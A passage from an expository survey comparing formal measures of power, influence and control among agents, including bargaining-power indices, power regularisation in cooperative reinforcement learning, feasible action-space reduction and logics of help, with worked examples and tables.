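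Both indices also leave out how the proposal came about, so they can't show whether Ruth would gain from drafting it or whether Sam would gain from being able to make a counter-offer.

### Giving one player another's preferences

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, extend the idea of a pivotal voter to games with any rules, as long as the players disagree about outcomes they can reach. In their example, a hawkish country, a dovish country and a moderate country form an alliance and agree on a moderate response to an attack. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. We can distinguish these cases by asking what the alliance would have done if the moderate country had been hawkish.

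Görlach and Motz calculate the power of a player *n* as follows:

1. Work out what happens when everyone has their actual preferences, and how good this is for *n*.
2. Give *n* the preferences *u*′ of another player and work out what happens now. Judge the result by *n*'s original preferences.
3. Divide the difference by the difference it would make to *n* if all the players switched together from *n*'s preferences to *u*′.
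4. Repeat this for each different set of preferences among the other players, and take the average.

In symbols,

ρ_*n* = average over *u*′ of [*v*(actual) − *v*(*n* has *u*′)] / [*v*(all have *n*'s preferences) − *v*(all have *u*′)],

where *v* is the payoff *n* can expect, always by its original preferences.

In the handover game, A fixes *a* and gets 1. If A had B's preferences, it would hand over, B would pick *c*, and A would get 0 by its original preferences. If both had A's preferences, the outcome would be *b*, worth 2 to A, and if both had B's, it would be *c*, worth 0. A's power is therefore (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. B gets 0. If B had A's preferences, it would pick *b*, so A would hand over and B would get 1 by its original preferences. B's power is therefore (0 − 1)/(2 − 1) = −1.

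A player has negative power when its own preferences make the outcome worse for it. Görlach and Motz give an example in which three players have to agree on a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 wants 0, player 2 wants 0.5 and player 3 wants 1. Player 1 makes player 2 an offer, and if player 2 refuses, players 2 and 3 bargain. If they are very patient, they meet halfway, at 0.75. Player 2 would therefore accept any number at least as close to 0.5 as 0.75 is, so player 1 offers 0.25. If player 3 had also wanted 0.5, player 1 would have had to offer 0.5, which is closer to the 1 that player 3 actually wants. The formula gives players 1 and 2 a power of 0.5 each and player 3 a power of −0.25.

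The division in step 3 adjusts for how much each player has at stake. Görlach and Motz apply this to a cartel whose members cannot pay one another. If a firm would stop producing when acting in another firm's interests, its power equals its profit divided by what it would earn as a monopolist. In their example, three firms with different costs could earn about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 as monopolists. If each earned 0.04 in the cartel, their power would be about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33. The firm with the highest costs would have the most power because it would earn the largest share of its monopoly profit.

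A high payoff doesn't imply power. Suppose chance gives player 1 a whole cake nine times out of ten. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a division and keeps everything, since player 1 gains nothing by refusing. Economists often measure bargaining power by a player's expected share, which for player 1 is 0.9. Barry would have called player 1 lucky, and Görlach and Motz give player 1 a power of 0, because the outcome would be the same whatever player 1 wanted.

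### Why the formula has this form

Many formulas could compare actual and imagined preferences. Görlach and Motz choose theirs by stating five axioms:

- **Null players:** a player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- **Local dictators:** a player has a power of 1 if, given what the others actually want, changing this player's preferences always has the same result as giving the new preferences to everyone.
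- **Compound games:** if chance decides which of several games the players play, and they see which it is, a player's power is the average of its power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This applies only if full agreement would be worth the same in each game.
- **Proportionality:** if a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect in one game as a larger change has in another, the player has proportionally more power in the first game.
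- **Irrelevant extensions:** considering more preferences that the players might have had, but don't have, leaves their power unchanged.

They prove that only one formula satisfies all five axioms. The axiom on irrelevant extensions implies that the formula can use only preferences that some player actually has. The axiom on compound games implies that the formula is a weighted sum of payoffs. Since null players must score 0, this sum must consist of differences that are zero when a player's preferences don't matter. The axiom on local dictators limits these to changes in the player's own preferences and fixes the scale. Proportionality then determines the weights when the players have more than two different sets of preferences.

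The proof covers games in which each player would rather have everyone share that player's preferences than those of at least one other player. It also assumes that when two players' preferences differ, neither player is indifferent between everyone sharing the first's preferences and everyone sharing the second's.

The uniqueness result is only as convincing as its axioms. An earlier version, *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023), measured how a change in one player's preferences affected everyone's utility, not only that player's own. That formula also uniquely satisfied its own axioms, but only for two players.

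In a vote, the 2024 formula gives a pivotal voter a power of 1 and any other voter 0. When the voters all agree, there is no conflict of interest and the formula is undefined, so Görlach and Motz apply the same rule by convention. A voter's average power is then the Penrose–Banzhaf index if each voter's opinion is decided by a coin toss, or the Shapley–Shubik index if every number of yes votes is equally likely.

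Unlike those indices, the formula can also compare rules of procedure. Görlach and Motz ran many simulations of a committee that sends bills to a three-member legislature, drawing everyone's preferred policy and the status quo at random each time.

| Rules | Power of the committee | Power of each legislator |
|---|---|---|
| The committee must propose a bill, and legislators may amend it | 0 | 0.47 |
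| The committee may withhold the bill, and legislators may amend it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The committee proposes a bill, and legislators can only accept or reject it | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Changing one player's preferences at a time can hide the power that several players have together. Görlach and Motz estimated a model from EU legislative decisions made between 2009 and 2019. Of the three institutions that make EU law, the Parliament had the most power on its own, but the Commission and the Council together had far more. These two usually wanted the same thing, so if one had changed its mind, the other would still have used its veto. For the same reason, if two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment and we remove them one at a time, neither seems to have broken it.

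### Which preferences to try

Görlach and Motz leave researchers to choose which preferences to consider, a choice they call "essentially arbitrary". De Luca (2025) objects to this in *Mapping Power Relations*, but the objection is weaker than it looks as a criticism of Görlach and Motz's numbers, because the axiom on irrelevant extensions was meant to deal with it. However many preferences a researcher lists, the formula uses only those that the other players actually have.

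This creates a different problem, because the result now depends on who is present. Suppose a bystander can't affect the handover game but values *a* at 2, *b* at 1 and *c* at 0. We now have to try the bystander's preferences on A and B as well. A's power falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and B's rises from −1 to −0.75, although neither has gained or lost an option. The axiom doesn't prevent this, because it covers extra preferences but not extra players.

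De Luca's solution is to try the same attitudes in every game. An agent's attitude consists of a weight for each player's payoff, including its own. With two agents, A chooses as though its payoff were

*x* · (payoff to A) + *y* · (payoff to B).

If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, A is selfish. If *x* is 0, A cares only about B, and wants to help B if *y* is 1 or harm B if *y* is −1. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so De Luca scales them to make *x*² + *y*² = 1. A's possible attitudes then form a circle, and so do B's. He calls the set of all combinations of attitudes the *preference space*.

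De Luca's earlier paper, *Power Relations in Game Theory* (2023), used such weights to define power itself: A has power over B to the extent that B takes A's payoff into account. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who gives the other's payoff as much weight as its own will cooperate. The other player still defects and loses nothing, while the first loses 6. This describes what obedience would lead to, but not who could obtain it. In the 2025 paper, the weights are hypothetical, and De Luca uses them to find how much difference an agent's attitude would make.

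His measure of *i*'s power over *j* is

ρ_*ij* = [*j*'s payoff if *i* wants to help *j* − *j*'s payoff if *i* wants to harm *j*] / [*j*'s payoff if everyone wants to help *j* − *j*'s payoff if everyone wants to harm *j*].

In the numerator, all the other players, including *j*, are selfish. In the handover game, A can help B most by handing over, since B then picks *c* and gets 2. A can harm B most by fixing *a*, which gives B 0. A and B together could not bring about a better or worse result for B, so A's power over B is 2/2 = 1.

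If B wants to help A, it will pick *b*, so A lets B choose and gets 2. If B wants to harm A, it will pick *c*, but A foresees this and chooses *a* itself, which gives A 1. Together they could give A as little as 0 or as much as 2. B's power over A is the difference between A's two results divided by this range, or (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

An agent's power over its own payoff compares what it gets when it is selfish with what it gets when it wants to harm itself. B gets 0 when it is selfish. If it wanted to harm itself, it would pick *b*, which is worth 1 to it, over *c*, which is worth 2. A would then hand over, and B would get 1. B's power over its own payoff is therefore (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

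| | Power over A's payoff | Power over B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 |

De Luca calls a negative value like this the *Self-Harm Paradox*. It can also occur when the players move at the same time, as in his example. Each pair of numbers lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player picks left | Second player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
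| First player picks down | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

Up is always better for the first player, so the second player picks left and both get 1. If the first player wanted to harm itself, it would pick down. The second player would then pick right, and the first player would get 2. Its power over its own payoff is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

De Luca's table for the handover game separates A's control over B's payoff from A's control over its own, which a single score combines. A completely determines B's payoff but has only half of the possible control over its own. The table also avoids the bystander problem, since every game has the same extreme attitudes.

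A power value of 1 can still depend on the other agent's preferences, although De Luca describes it as dictatorial control, with everyone else's preferences irrelevant. If B wanted to harm itself, it would pick *b*, and A could give it a payoff of at most 1, so A's power over B would be only 0.5. De Luca also has a version of the formula that averages over all the attitudes the other players might have. On that version, A's power over B is 0.75, because half of B's possible attitudes would lead it to pick *b*. B's power over A stays at 0.5.

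De Luca also uses the preference space to summarise a whole game. For each player, he averages the possible attitudes, giving more weight to those with which the player gets a higher payoff. The result is the attitude that tends to benefit the player. He then divides these average attitudes into three shares that add up to 1: self-regard, reciprocity (two players help each other or harm each other) and hierarchy (one gives more than it gets back).

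The Prisoner's Dilemma has no hierarchy, because the players are in the same position, but it has a lot of mutual antagonism. In one of De Luca's three-player games, the second and third players help the first by serving their own interests, while the first hurts them both by serving its own. The share of hierarchy is 0.61, and De Luca describes the first player as dominant, though it does nothing to make the others' interests suit it. Much of its position would count as luck in Barry's terms, so the index of hierarchy measures something broader than control.

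### When the number depends on the equilibrium

The −0.5 for B's power over its own payoff assumes that we work backwards from B's choice. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose again that B wants to harm itself. In one equilibrium, A hands over and B picks *b*. In another, A fixes *a* because B's strategy is to pick *c* if A hands over. B would not want to pick *c* at that point, but as long as A fixes *a*, B never gets to choose and so gains nothing by changing its strategy.

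De Luca discards any equilibrium that leaves some player worse off than another equilibrium does and nobody better off, then averages the rest. Both equilibria remain here, because A prefers the first and a self-harming B prefers the second. B gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5. When B is selfish, the only result is *a*, which gives B 0.

| Equilibrium assumed when B wants to harm itself | B's payoff | B's power over its own payoff |
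|---|---|---|
| A hands over, B picks *b* (working backwards) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average of the two equilibria | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| A fixes *a*, B would pick *c* | 0 | 0 |

Even the average depends on how we count the equilibria. There are infinitely many others in which A fixes *a* and B chooses at random, picking *c* with probability at least one half. If we gave each of these the same weight as the other two, the average would approach 0 as we included more of them.

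Görlach and Motz face the same difficulty in a model of a married couple. The husband and wife each divide their time between paid work and housework. Each keeps their own earnings, but both benefit from the housework. If the wife's wage is very slightly lower than the husband's, the only equilibrium is one in which he works full time and she does all the housework. When housework has a weight of 0.6, his power under the formula is about 0.69 and hers is about 0.09.

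If the couple's wages are exactly equal, any division of the same total amount of housework is an equilibrium. Görlach and Motz point out that the couple might still follow a social convention that the husband does none. In that case their power stays at 0.69 and 0.09. If every division is equally likely, each has a power of about 0.39. The wages, preferences and options are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the couple expect of each other.

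Such expectations may be part of what we mean by power, since a husband who benefits from a convention does have an advantage over his wife. But then the number reflects the convention as well as the rules of the game, and we need evidence about which equilibrium people are in. Görlach and Motz let researchers assign a probability to each equilibrium, but in the 2023 version they note that this has limits. In a well-known model of legislative bargaining, any division of the money can be an equilibrium, and they doubt that we could learn anything about bargaining power from such a large set. Where there is no evidence for one equilibrium over the others, it is better to report a range, such as −0.5 to 0 for B. The list of goals an agent can force needs no such range, because it includes only goals the agent can reach whatever the others do.

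### Training agents to limit each other's power

An agent may want to know how much a partner could hurt it, so that it can avoid depending on that partner too heavily. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built this concern into the training of artificial agents that work as a team. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones lead to more reward. Agents that learn only to maximise the team's reward may come to rely on each other so much that one failure makes the whole team fail.

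Li and Dennis define the power of agent *j* over agent *i* as the amount by which *j* could lower *i*'s expected reward by taking the worst possible action for one step, after which everyone carries on as planned. Each agent then maximises

task reward − λ · (power that others have over it),

where λ says how much reward the agent would give up to reduce its exposure. With several partners, the agent uses the average of their power over it.

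In one of the paper's small games, action X earns 3 if the partner cooperates but 0 if the partner turns hostile. Action Y earns 2 either way. The partner therefore has a power of 3 over an agent that plays X and none over one that plays Y. This makes X worth 3 − 3λ and Y worth 2, so the agent prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

In longer games, the agent must apply the penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after a partner has misbehaved. If it applied the penalty only at the start, it would try to earn as much as possible after a single hostile act, to limit the harm from that act. It would have no reason to guard against a second hostile act, so it would trust a partner more after the partner misbehaved.

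Li and Dennis tried two training methods:

- **Sample-based power regularisation (SBPR):** at each step of practice, there is a probability of λ that the partner takes the action that is worst for the learning agent.
- **Power regularisation via intrinsic motivation (PRIM):** the partner behaves normally, but at each step the training program estimates how much harm its worst action would do, and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

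They tested both in a version of the video game Overcooked. One cook has onions and the other has tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has its own pot some distance away, and both can reach a closer, shared pot. Within the time limit, they can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but only eight if both use their own. The cook using the shared pot risks the other spoiling a soup by adding the wrong ingredient, which neither can remove.

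With λ at 0.25, both methods greatly reduced the agents' exposure but lowered their reward by about a tenth. These figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001, so that ordinary mistakes hardly counted. Agents trained on task reward alone still used the shared pot, which gave their partners an average power of 140,000 over one agent and 242,000 over the other. SBPR did no better, with 297,000 and 78,000, because hostile actions were so rare that the agents seldom learned from them. With PRIM, which calculates the effect of a rare disaster at every step instead of waiting for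 one to happen, the figures fell to 138 and 132, and the task reward fell from 104.7 to 94.2.

The experiments support using the measure to make a team less fragile, at least in a small simulated kitchen with two agents. It is less suitable as a general measure of power, because Li and Dennis measure only the harm a partner could add to what it is doing now. A partner already doing its worst therefore counts as harmless. When A fixes *a* in the handover game, for example, B already gets its worst payoff, so A's power over B is 0 by this definition, whereas De Luca puts it at 1.

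Allowing only one hostile step also leaves out harm that builds over several steps. A cook who blocks a doorway for a moment barely delays the team, but one who stays there may stop all work. Li and Dennis suggest longer deviations as a subject for further research. They tested the methods only on teams that shared a reward, so they also leave open how well the methods work when the agents' interests differ.

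### The effect of the actions agents actually take

Stavrianos, who posts as midco, proposed a measure that requires no imagined preferences or hostile partners. In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, he takes the agents' strategies as given, including any random choices, and asks how much we learn about the outcome when we see what one agent did. The IMPACT of an action is

E[outcome | the action and what the agent knew] − E[outcome | what the agent knew],

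where the outcome is a number, such as someone's payoff, and E is its expected value.

Suppose several people each toss a coin and the payoff is the number of heads. Each head has an IMPACT of +1/2 and each tail −1/2, because a toss adds half a head on average. IMPACT also depends on what the agent knew, which avoids attributing an outcome to an agent when someone else determined it. Suppose a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Shouting "heads" always goes with winning, but the people who shout have no IMPACT because they already know how the coin fell.

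Stavrianos proves that if the size of IMPACT is measured by its variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the total over all agents and chance events cannot exceed the variance of the outcome. In the game of counting heads, each coin contributes 1/4, and together the coins account for all of the outcome's variance. He hoped to connect this result with the scarcity of POWER but offered only a conjecture. After a comment by Turner, he came to suspect that IMPACT is analogous to the Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley–Shubik index.

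The total can also fall well short of the limit. If A and B each set their hallway switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is on half the time whichever way A's switch points, so A has no IMPACT on the lamp. Neither does B, although either could have changed the result by moving their switch. IMPACT is also 0 for any agent that never varies its behaviour. In the handover game, A always fixes *a*, so neither A nor B has any IMPACT on either payoff, even though A could have given B 2 instead of 0.

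## How much one agent can change what another does

IMPACT, like most earlier measures, measures effects on payoffs, whereas Dahl asked how far A can change what B does. An agent can change another's payoff without changing their behaviour, and vice versa. For example, someone who secretly pays a neighbour's parking fine makes the neighbour better off without affecting what the neighbour does. A policeman who sends drivers down one of two equally quick streets changes their route but not their arrival time.

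Agent A can change agent B's behaviour by taking options away, for example by parking across B's drive. A can also change which option B picks without changing the options, for example by phoning B with some news. Researchers have proposed a measure for each, and the same act can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

### Taking options away

When a car pulls out at a junction, the other drivers have fewer safe things they can do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, turn this into a number. In their model, agents move on a grid, all at the same moment. Each can stay put or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 moves. A move is *feasible* if it doesn't lead to a collision or off the map. The *feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR) that agent *i* imposes on agent *j*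 is the share of *j*'s feasible moves that *i* takes away:

1. Choose a baseline move for each agent, to represent what people expect of it. Nobody may collide if all the agents make their baseline moves.
2. Suppose that *i* makes its baseline move while all the others do what they actually do. Count the moves open to *j*, and call this number *n*₀.
3. Put *i*'s actual move back and count again. Call this number *n*₁.
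4. Calculate FeAR = (*n*₀ − *n*₁)/*n*₀.

George and colleagues raise any result below −1 to −1 and add a tiny number to the denominator so that the formula works when *n*₀ is 0. They call *i* *assertive* towards *j* if the result is positive and *courteous* if it is negative.

In their first example, two agents stand in a lane with one empty cell between them. If the left agent stays put, the right agent has six feasible moves: one cell left, staying put, or one to four cells right. If the left agent moves one cell right, it fills the gap and the right agent has five. The measured effect of the left agent's move depends on which action is used as the baseline for comparison.

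| Baseline for the left agent | Moves open to the right agent under the baseline | Moves open after the left agent moves one cell right | FeAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Move one cell right | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Move two cells right | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |

Dahl compared A's act with A not performing it, but George and colleagues point out that doing nothing is impossible in traffic, since a car that stands still blocks the road. They therefore build a norm into the baseline. The same move then counts as assertive where cars are supposed to stand still and courteous where they are supposed to keep up a good speed. This suits their purpose of assigning causal responsibility, but it also means that an agent who does what people expect always scores 0. By this measure, a bouncer whose job is to stand in the doorway takes away nobody's options.

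A later version allows any speed and direction. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of moves with the range of accelerations that avoid a collision. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, which leaves the pedestrian 30% fewer options, and scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, and scores −0.1. Speeding up can also leave the other agent more options. In one case where two paths cross, an agent that speeds up scores −0.2 because it gets out of the way sooner, and one that slows down scores 0.1.

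*i*'s score doesn't depend on what *j* does. In another case, two agents restrict a third, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.1 whether the third hits either of them or gets through. FeAR therefore measures an effect on what *j* could do. It also treats all options as equally valuable, so blocking a move that *j* would never make counts as much as blocking the one *j* wanted.

### When several agents block the same option

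Suppose two people each put a padlock on the same door. Taking off either padlock leaves the door shut, so each of them has a FeAR of 0, although together they have shut someone in. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by giving a whole group its baseline moves at once and then applying the same formula. They distinguish three basic kinds of influence:

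- **Solo:** the agent takes options away by itself.
- **Coupled:** each member of a group scores 0 alone, but the group scores more than 0, as with the two padlocks.
- **Mediated:** the agent scores 0 alone, but adds to the score of a group that already takes options away.

For an example of mediated influence, suppose B is in a room that opens onto a corridor with two further rooms. Ann locks the door to the corridor and Bob locks one of the further rooms, so B can only stay put. If only Ann had left her door open, B could have stayed or entered the unlocked room, so Ann's score is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. If only Bob had left his door open, B could not have reached it and would still have had one option, so Bob's score is 0. If both had left their doors open, B would have had three options, so their joint score is (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

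To rank the agents who restrict *j*, George and colleagues first set aside anyone who gives *j* extra options. They then look for single agents who restrict *j*, then pairs, then larger groups, and put all the agents they find in the top tier. The next tier contains agents who add to the restriction only once everyone in the top tier makes their baseline move, and so on. Ann would be in the top tier and Bob in the second.

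They apply this to a robot that crosses the paths of seven pedestrians. The robot restricts three of them according to the individual scores and all seven according to the group scores. For one pedestrian, the number of agents responsible rises from one to four.

George and colleagues also simulated eight agents at a crossing, with 250 cases for each of three kinds of behaviour. Group effects were most common when the agents pushed across aggressively, less common when they all crossed gently in the same direction, and least common when they moved at random. Group effects also became rarer as the other agents got further away.

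The group method always finds at least as many responsible agents as the individual method, so the simulations measure how often restrictions overlap but don't test whether the method assigns responsibility correctly. The simulated agents also never reacted to one another. The work of checking every group grows quickly as agents are added, and seven agents already form 127 groups, though the tiers save some of this work.

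George and colleagues designed FeAR for agents who move at the same time, but we can try it on the handover game. Suppose A's baseline is to hand over, which gives B two options, but A fixes *a* instead. B can still plan to pick *b* or *c*, but neither plan affects the outcome. If we count plans, A has taken nothing away and scores 0. If we count only choices that affect the outcome, A has taken away both and scores (2 − 0)/2 = 1. The second count seems better, because a choice that can't affect the outcome is hardly an option. But this score depends on the baseline. If A's baseline is to fix *a*, then fixing *a* scores 0 and handing over scores −1.

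B moves last and can't take away any of A's options, so B's FeAR score is 0. But A fixes *a* only because B would pick *c*, so B still changes what A does. FeAR cannot detect this kind of influence.

### Changing which option the other agent picks

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents with an extra reward for changing what other agents do. They calculate A's influence on B at each step as follows:

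1. Find the probability of each action B might take, given what A just did.
2. Replace A's action with others that A could have taken, and find B's probabilities again.
3. Average B's probabilities over all of A's possible actions, weighted by how likely A was to take each one.
4. Measure how far B's probabilities after A's actual action differ from this average.

The usual measure of the difference in step 4 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For an action *a* by A,

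influence of *a* = Σ_*b* *p*(*b* | *a*) · log₂[*p*(*b* | *a*)/*p*(*b*)],

where the sum runs over B's actions *b*, *p*(*b* | *a*) is the probability from step 1 and *p*(*b*) is the average from step 3. The result is 0 if B would behave in the same way whatever A did.

Suppose A either points to the right or does nothing. B always goes right when A points, and goes right half the time when A does nothing. If A points half the time, B goes right three times in four, so the influence of pointing is log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.42 bits.

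| A's action | Chance that B goes right | Influence if A points half the time | Influence if A points one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1 | 0.42 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Does nothing | 1/2 | 0.21 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Average over A's actions | | 0.31 bits | 0.09 bits |

The average in the last row is the mutual information between A's action and B's, whereas empowerment is based on A's action and the future state.

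B responds the same way to pointing in both columns, so Dahl's *M* is 1/2 in each. The influence score changes because it compares A's action with what A usually does, so a rare gesture counts for more than a common one. As with IMPACT, an agent that always acts the same way scores 0.

Like *M*, the score doesn't depend on what A wants B to do, so it measures influence rather than control.

### Why correlation is not influence

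Two strangers at a bus stop open their umbrellas whenever it rains. If it rains half the time, their actions share 1 bit of mutual information, although neither affects the other. The mutual information in the table reflects influence only because we assumed that B was responding to A and that nothing else was affecting both.

One remedy is an *intervention*, in which we make A open the umbrella at times chosen by a coin toss and check whether B's behaviour changes. It doesn't, so A has no influence on B.

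This kind of intervention measures an average effect, so it can miss influence in particular situations. Suppose that when A waves, B goes left in the rain and right in the sun, and when A doesn't wave, B does the opposite. If rain and sun are equally common, B goes left half the time whether or not A waves, yet in any given weather A determines B's direction. A *counterfactual* comparison detects this influence because it changes only A's action and keeps the rest of the situation as it was.

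Jaques and colleagues use counterfactuals, changing only what A did while holding fixed what B sees and the contents of its memory. They can do this because B is a neural network, which, unlike a person, can be run again with a different input. In one of their experiments, each agent instead learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its own influence. These estimates depend on accurate predictions, so Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for influence only when the other agent was in view.

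The same problem arises in studies of communication between artificial agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where it changes what the receiver does. An agent can learn to report its actions faithfully even if no other agent acts on the reports. The paper therefore recommends changing the message and checking whether the receiver's next action changes. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, classes one of Jaques and colleagues' own measures as evidence of signalling only. That measure is how consistently a speaker uses the same symbol for the same action.

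### What the influence reward taught agents to do

Jaques and colleagues used two games in which five agents collect apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and whoever is cleaning cannot pick apples. In *Harvest*, apples grow back slowly if the agents pick too many at once. In both games, agents with the influence reward eventually collected more apples in total than agents without it. They also did better than agents who could see one another's actions but got no influence reward, so seeing those actions doesn't explain the result. Each comparison used the best settings found for each method, with five training runs.

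In one run of *Cleanup*, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple. When it moved, a second agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view and went after the apple, so the first agent gained influence by revealing true information.

In another experiment, the agents could send messages, and only the part of the network that chose messages got the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages can influence a listener only if they are useful, because the listener learns from the apples it collects itself and is free to ignore them. Agents that were influenced more by messages collected more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. This is again only a correlation, and agents that learned well for some other reason might both listen more and collect more. The argument also assumes that the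 agents meet repeatedly, so that listeners learn to ignore a liar. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for a single meeting.

They also built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either open it or keep eating apples. An agent without the influence reward never opened the box, while an agent with the reward opened it in 88% of runs. Under FeAR, opening the box counts as courteous because it gives the trapped agent more options. But if the agent could also have shut others in, it might have learned to do that from the influence reward, since locking someone up changes their behaviour too.

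Later work changed what agents are rewarded for. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for affecting another agent's next state, which would include pushing it aside. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies influence on another agent by the reward that agent receives, so influence is rewarded only if the other agent does well. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent instead tries to increase control over its own future states and treats the others as interference. None of these training objectives specifies when influence amounts to control.

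### Controlling what someone else brings about

In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard use logic to study how one agent can change what another does. In their system, E_A φ means that A brings it about that φ is true. We can write T_B φ for "B tries to bring it about that φ". Whatever an agent brings about is true, but an agent can try without succeeding. No agent can bring about a tautology.

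They call it *strong* control when A brings it about that B brings something about, or E_A E_B φ. In *weak* or *guidance* control, B acts on its own wishes and A controls what comes of it. One kind of guidance control is help:

E_A(T_B φ → φ) ∧ T_B φ.

Bottazzi and Troquard say that A helps B when B tries to make φ true and A ensures that φ will be true if B tries. Their main example comes from the philosopher Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. Sometimes the boy got the food into his mouth, and when he missed, his father put it there. Bottazzi and Troquard count this as help even when the boy manages alone, because his father was ready to step in.

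The same formula covers obstruction if we replace the second φ with "not φ". For example, a driver who speeds up slightly whenever the car beside him tries to change lanes brings it about that the other car does not get into his lane if its driver tries.

The rule about tautologies excludes one kind of false credit. Suppose A claims to have ensured that if B brings about φ, then φ is true. This conditional is true whatever A does, so A cannot have brought it about.

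On this account, the boy brings it about that he has food in his mouth, although his father would have seen to it anyway. Bottazzi and Troquard defend this with the philosopher John Martin Fischer's example of a faulty car that turns right whichever way the driver steers. A driver who steers right controls the car in one sense, since it turns right because of his steering, but he could not have made it turn left. He would not control the car under van der Hoek and colleagues' two-sided test, because he can't make it do anything else. He also would not control it under Chin and colleagues' rule against foregone conclusions if the car would have turned right without any steering.

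Help in this sense requires neither an intention to help nor the other person's consent. A defender who accidentally deflects a shot into his own net has helped the striker. This is a very broad notion of control, since few people would say the defender controlled anything. The logic also has no degrees, and we must already know who brought what about to use it. In the original handover game, A can foresee that B will pick *c* if A hands over, but B could still pick *b*. The logic is consistent both with saying that A brings about B's choice of *c* and with saying that A doesn't.

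### Three test cases

Three situations show how much these accounts disagree. In the first, A truthfully tells B that a bridge is closed, and B takes another road into town. In the second, A locks the door of a room where B is reading and doesn't want to leave. In the third, which is Dahl's example, A is a lecturer who threatens to fail a student, Jones, unless he reads a book. The influence scores are calculated assuming that A speaks, locks the door or makes the threat half the time, and that Jones responds as Dahl supposed.

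| Case | FeAR | Influence reward | Bottazzi and Troquard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tells B that the bridge is closed | 0 | 1 bit, if B would otherwise have driven to the bridge | A helps B get to town |
| A locks the door while B reads | 1/2 | 0 bits | No control, because B does not try to leave |
| The lecturer threatens Jones | 0 | 0.92 bits | Strong control over Jones's reading |

The first row would look much the same if A had lied. A false report that sends B away from an open bridge leaves B's physical options unchanged and changes B's route just as much. Neither number reflects whether the report is true, which we need to know to distinguish informing from deceiving. Bottazzi and Troquard's account may distinguish them, but only if the lie makes B fail. If the other road also leads to town, the liar may still count as having helped B.

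The measured influence of an informant on B depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose the informant reports every closure and never raises a false alarm, and B turns around because of a report. If we hold the closure fixed, the informant was certain to report it, so the influence is 0. Jaques and colleagues hold fixed only what B can see and remembers. Given only that, the informant might have had nothing to report, so the influence is positive. This seems the better choice, since the report did change what B did.

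In the second row, B would have stayed in the room anyway. Until B tries the handle, only FeAR counts the lock as control, because only FeAR includes options that B doesn't want to use. Once B tries it, Bottazzi and Troquard's account does too, since A has brought it about that B stays inside if B tries to leave.

FeAR gives the lecturer's threat a score of 0 because Jones can still leave the book unread. But he can no longer leave it unread and pass the course. If we count that combination as an option, the lecturer has taken one away, so the score depends on how we describe Jones's options. Bottazzi and Troquard exclude coercion from guidance control because the wish to read is not Jones's own.

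If the lecturer makes the same threat every year, the influence score falls to 0 because the actual behaviour and the average are the same. But Jones still reads only because of the threat, and Dahl's *M* is still 0.98. Jones's response also depends on whether he believes the lecturer would fail him, and none of the three accounts explains what makes a threat believable.

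## Control through commitment and repeated play

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Suppose the lecturer who threatened to fail Jones would have to set and mark a second examination for him if he did so. If Jones still hasn't read the book when the holidays end, failing him only makes work for the lecturer. If Jones foresees this, he can ignore the threat. But suppose the lecturer gives up the right to change grades and hands the grading to a computer that fails anyone who hasn't read the book. The lecturer now has more control over Jones, even though he has fewer options.

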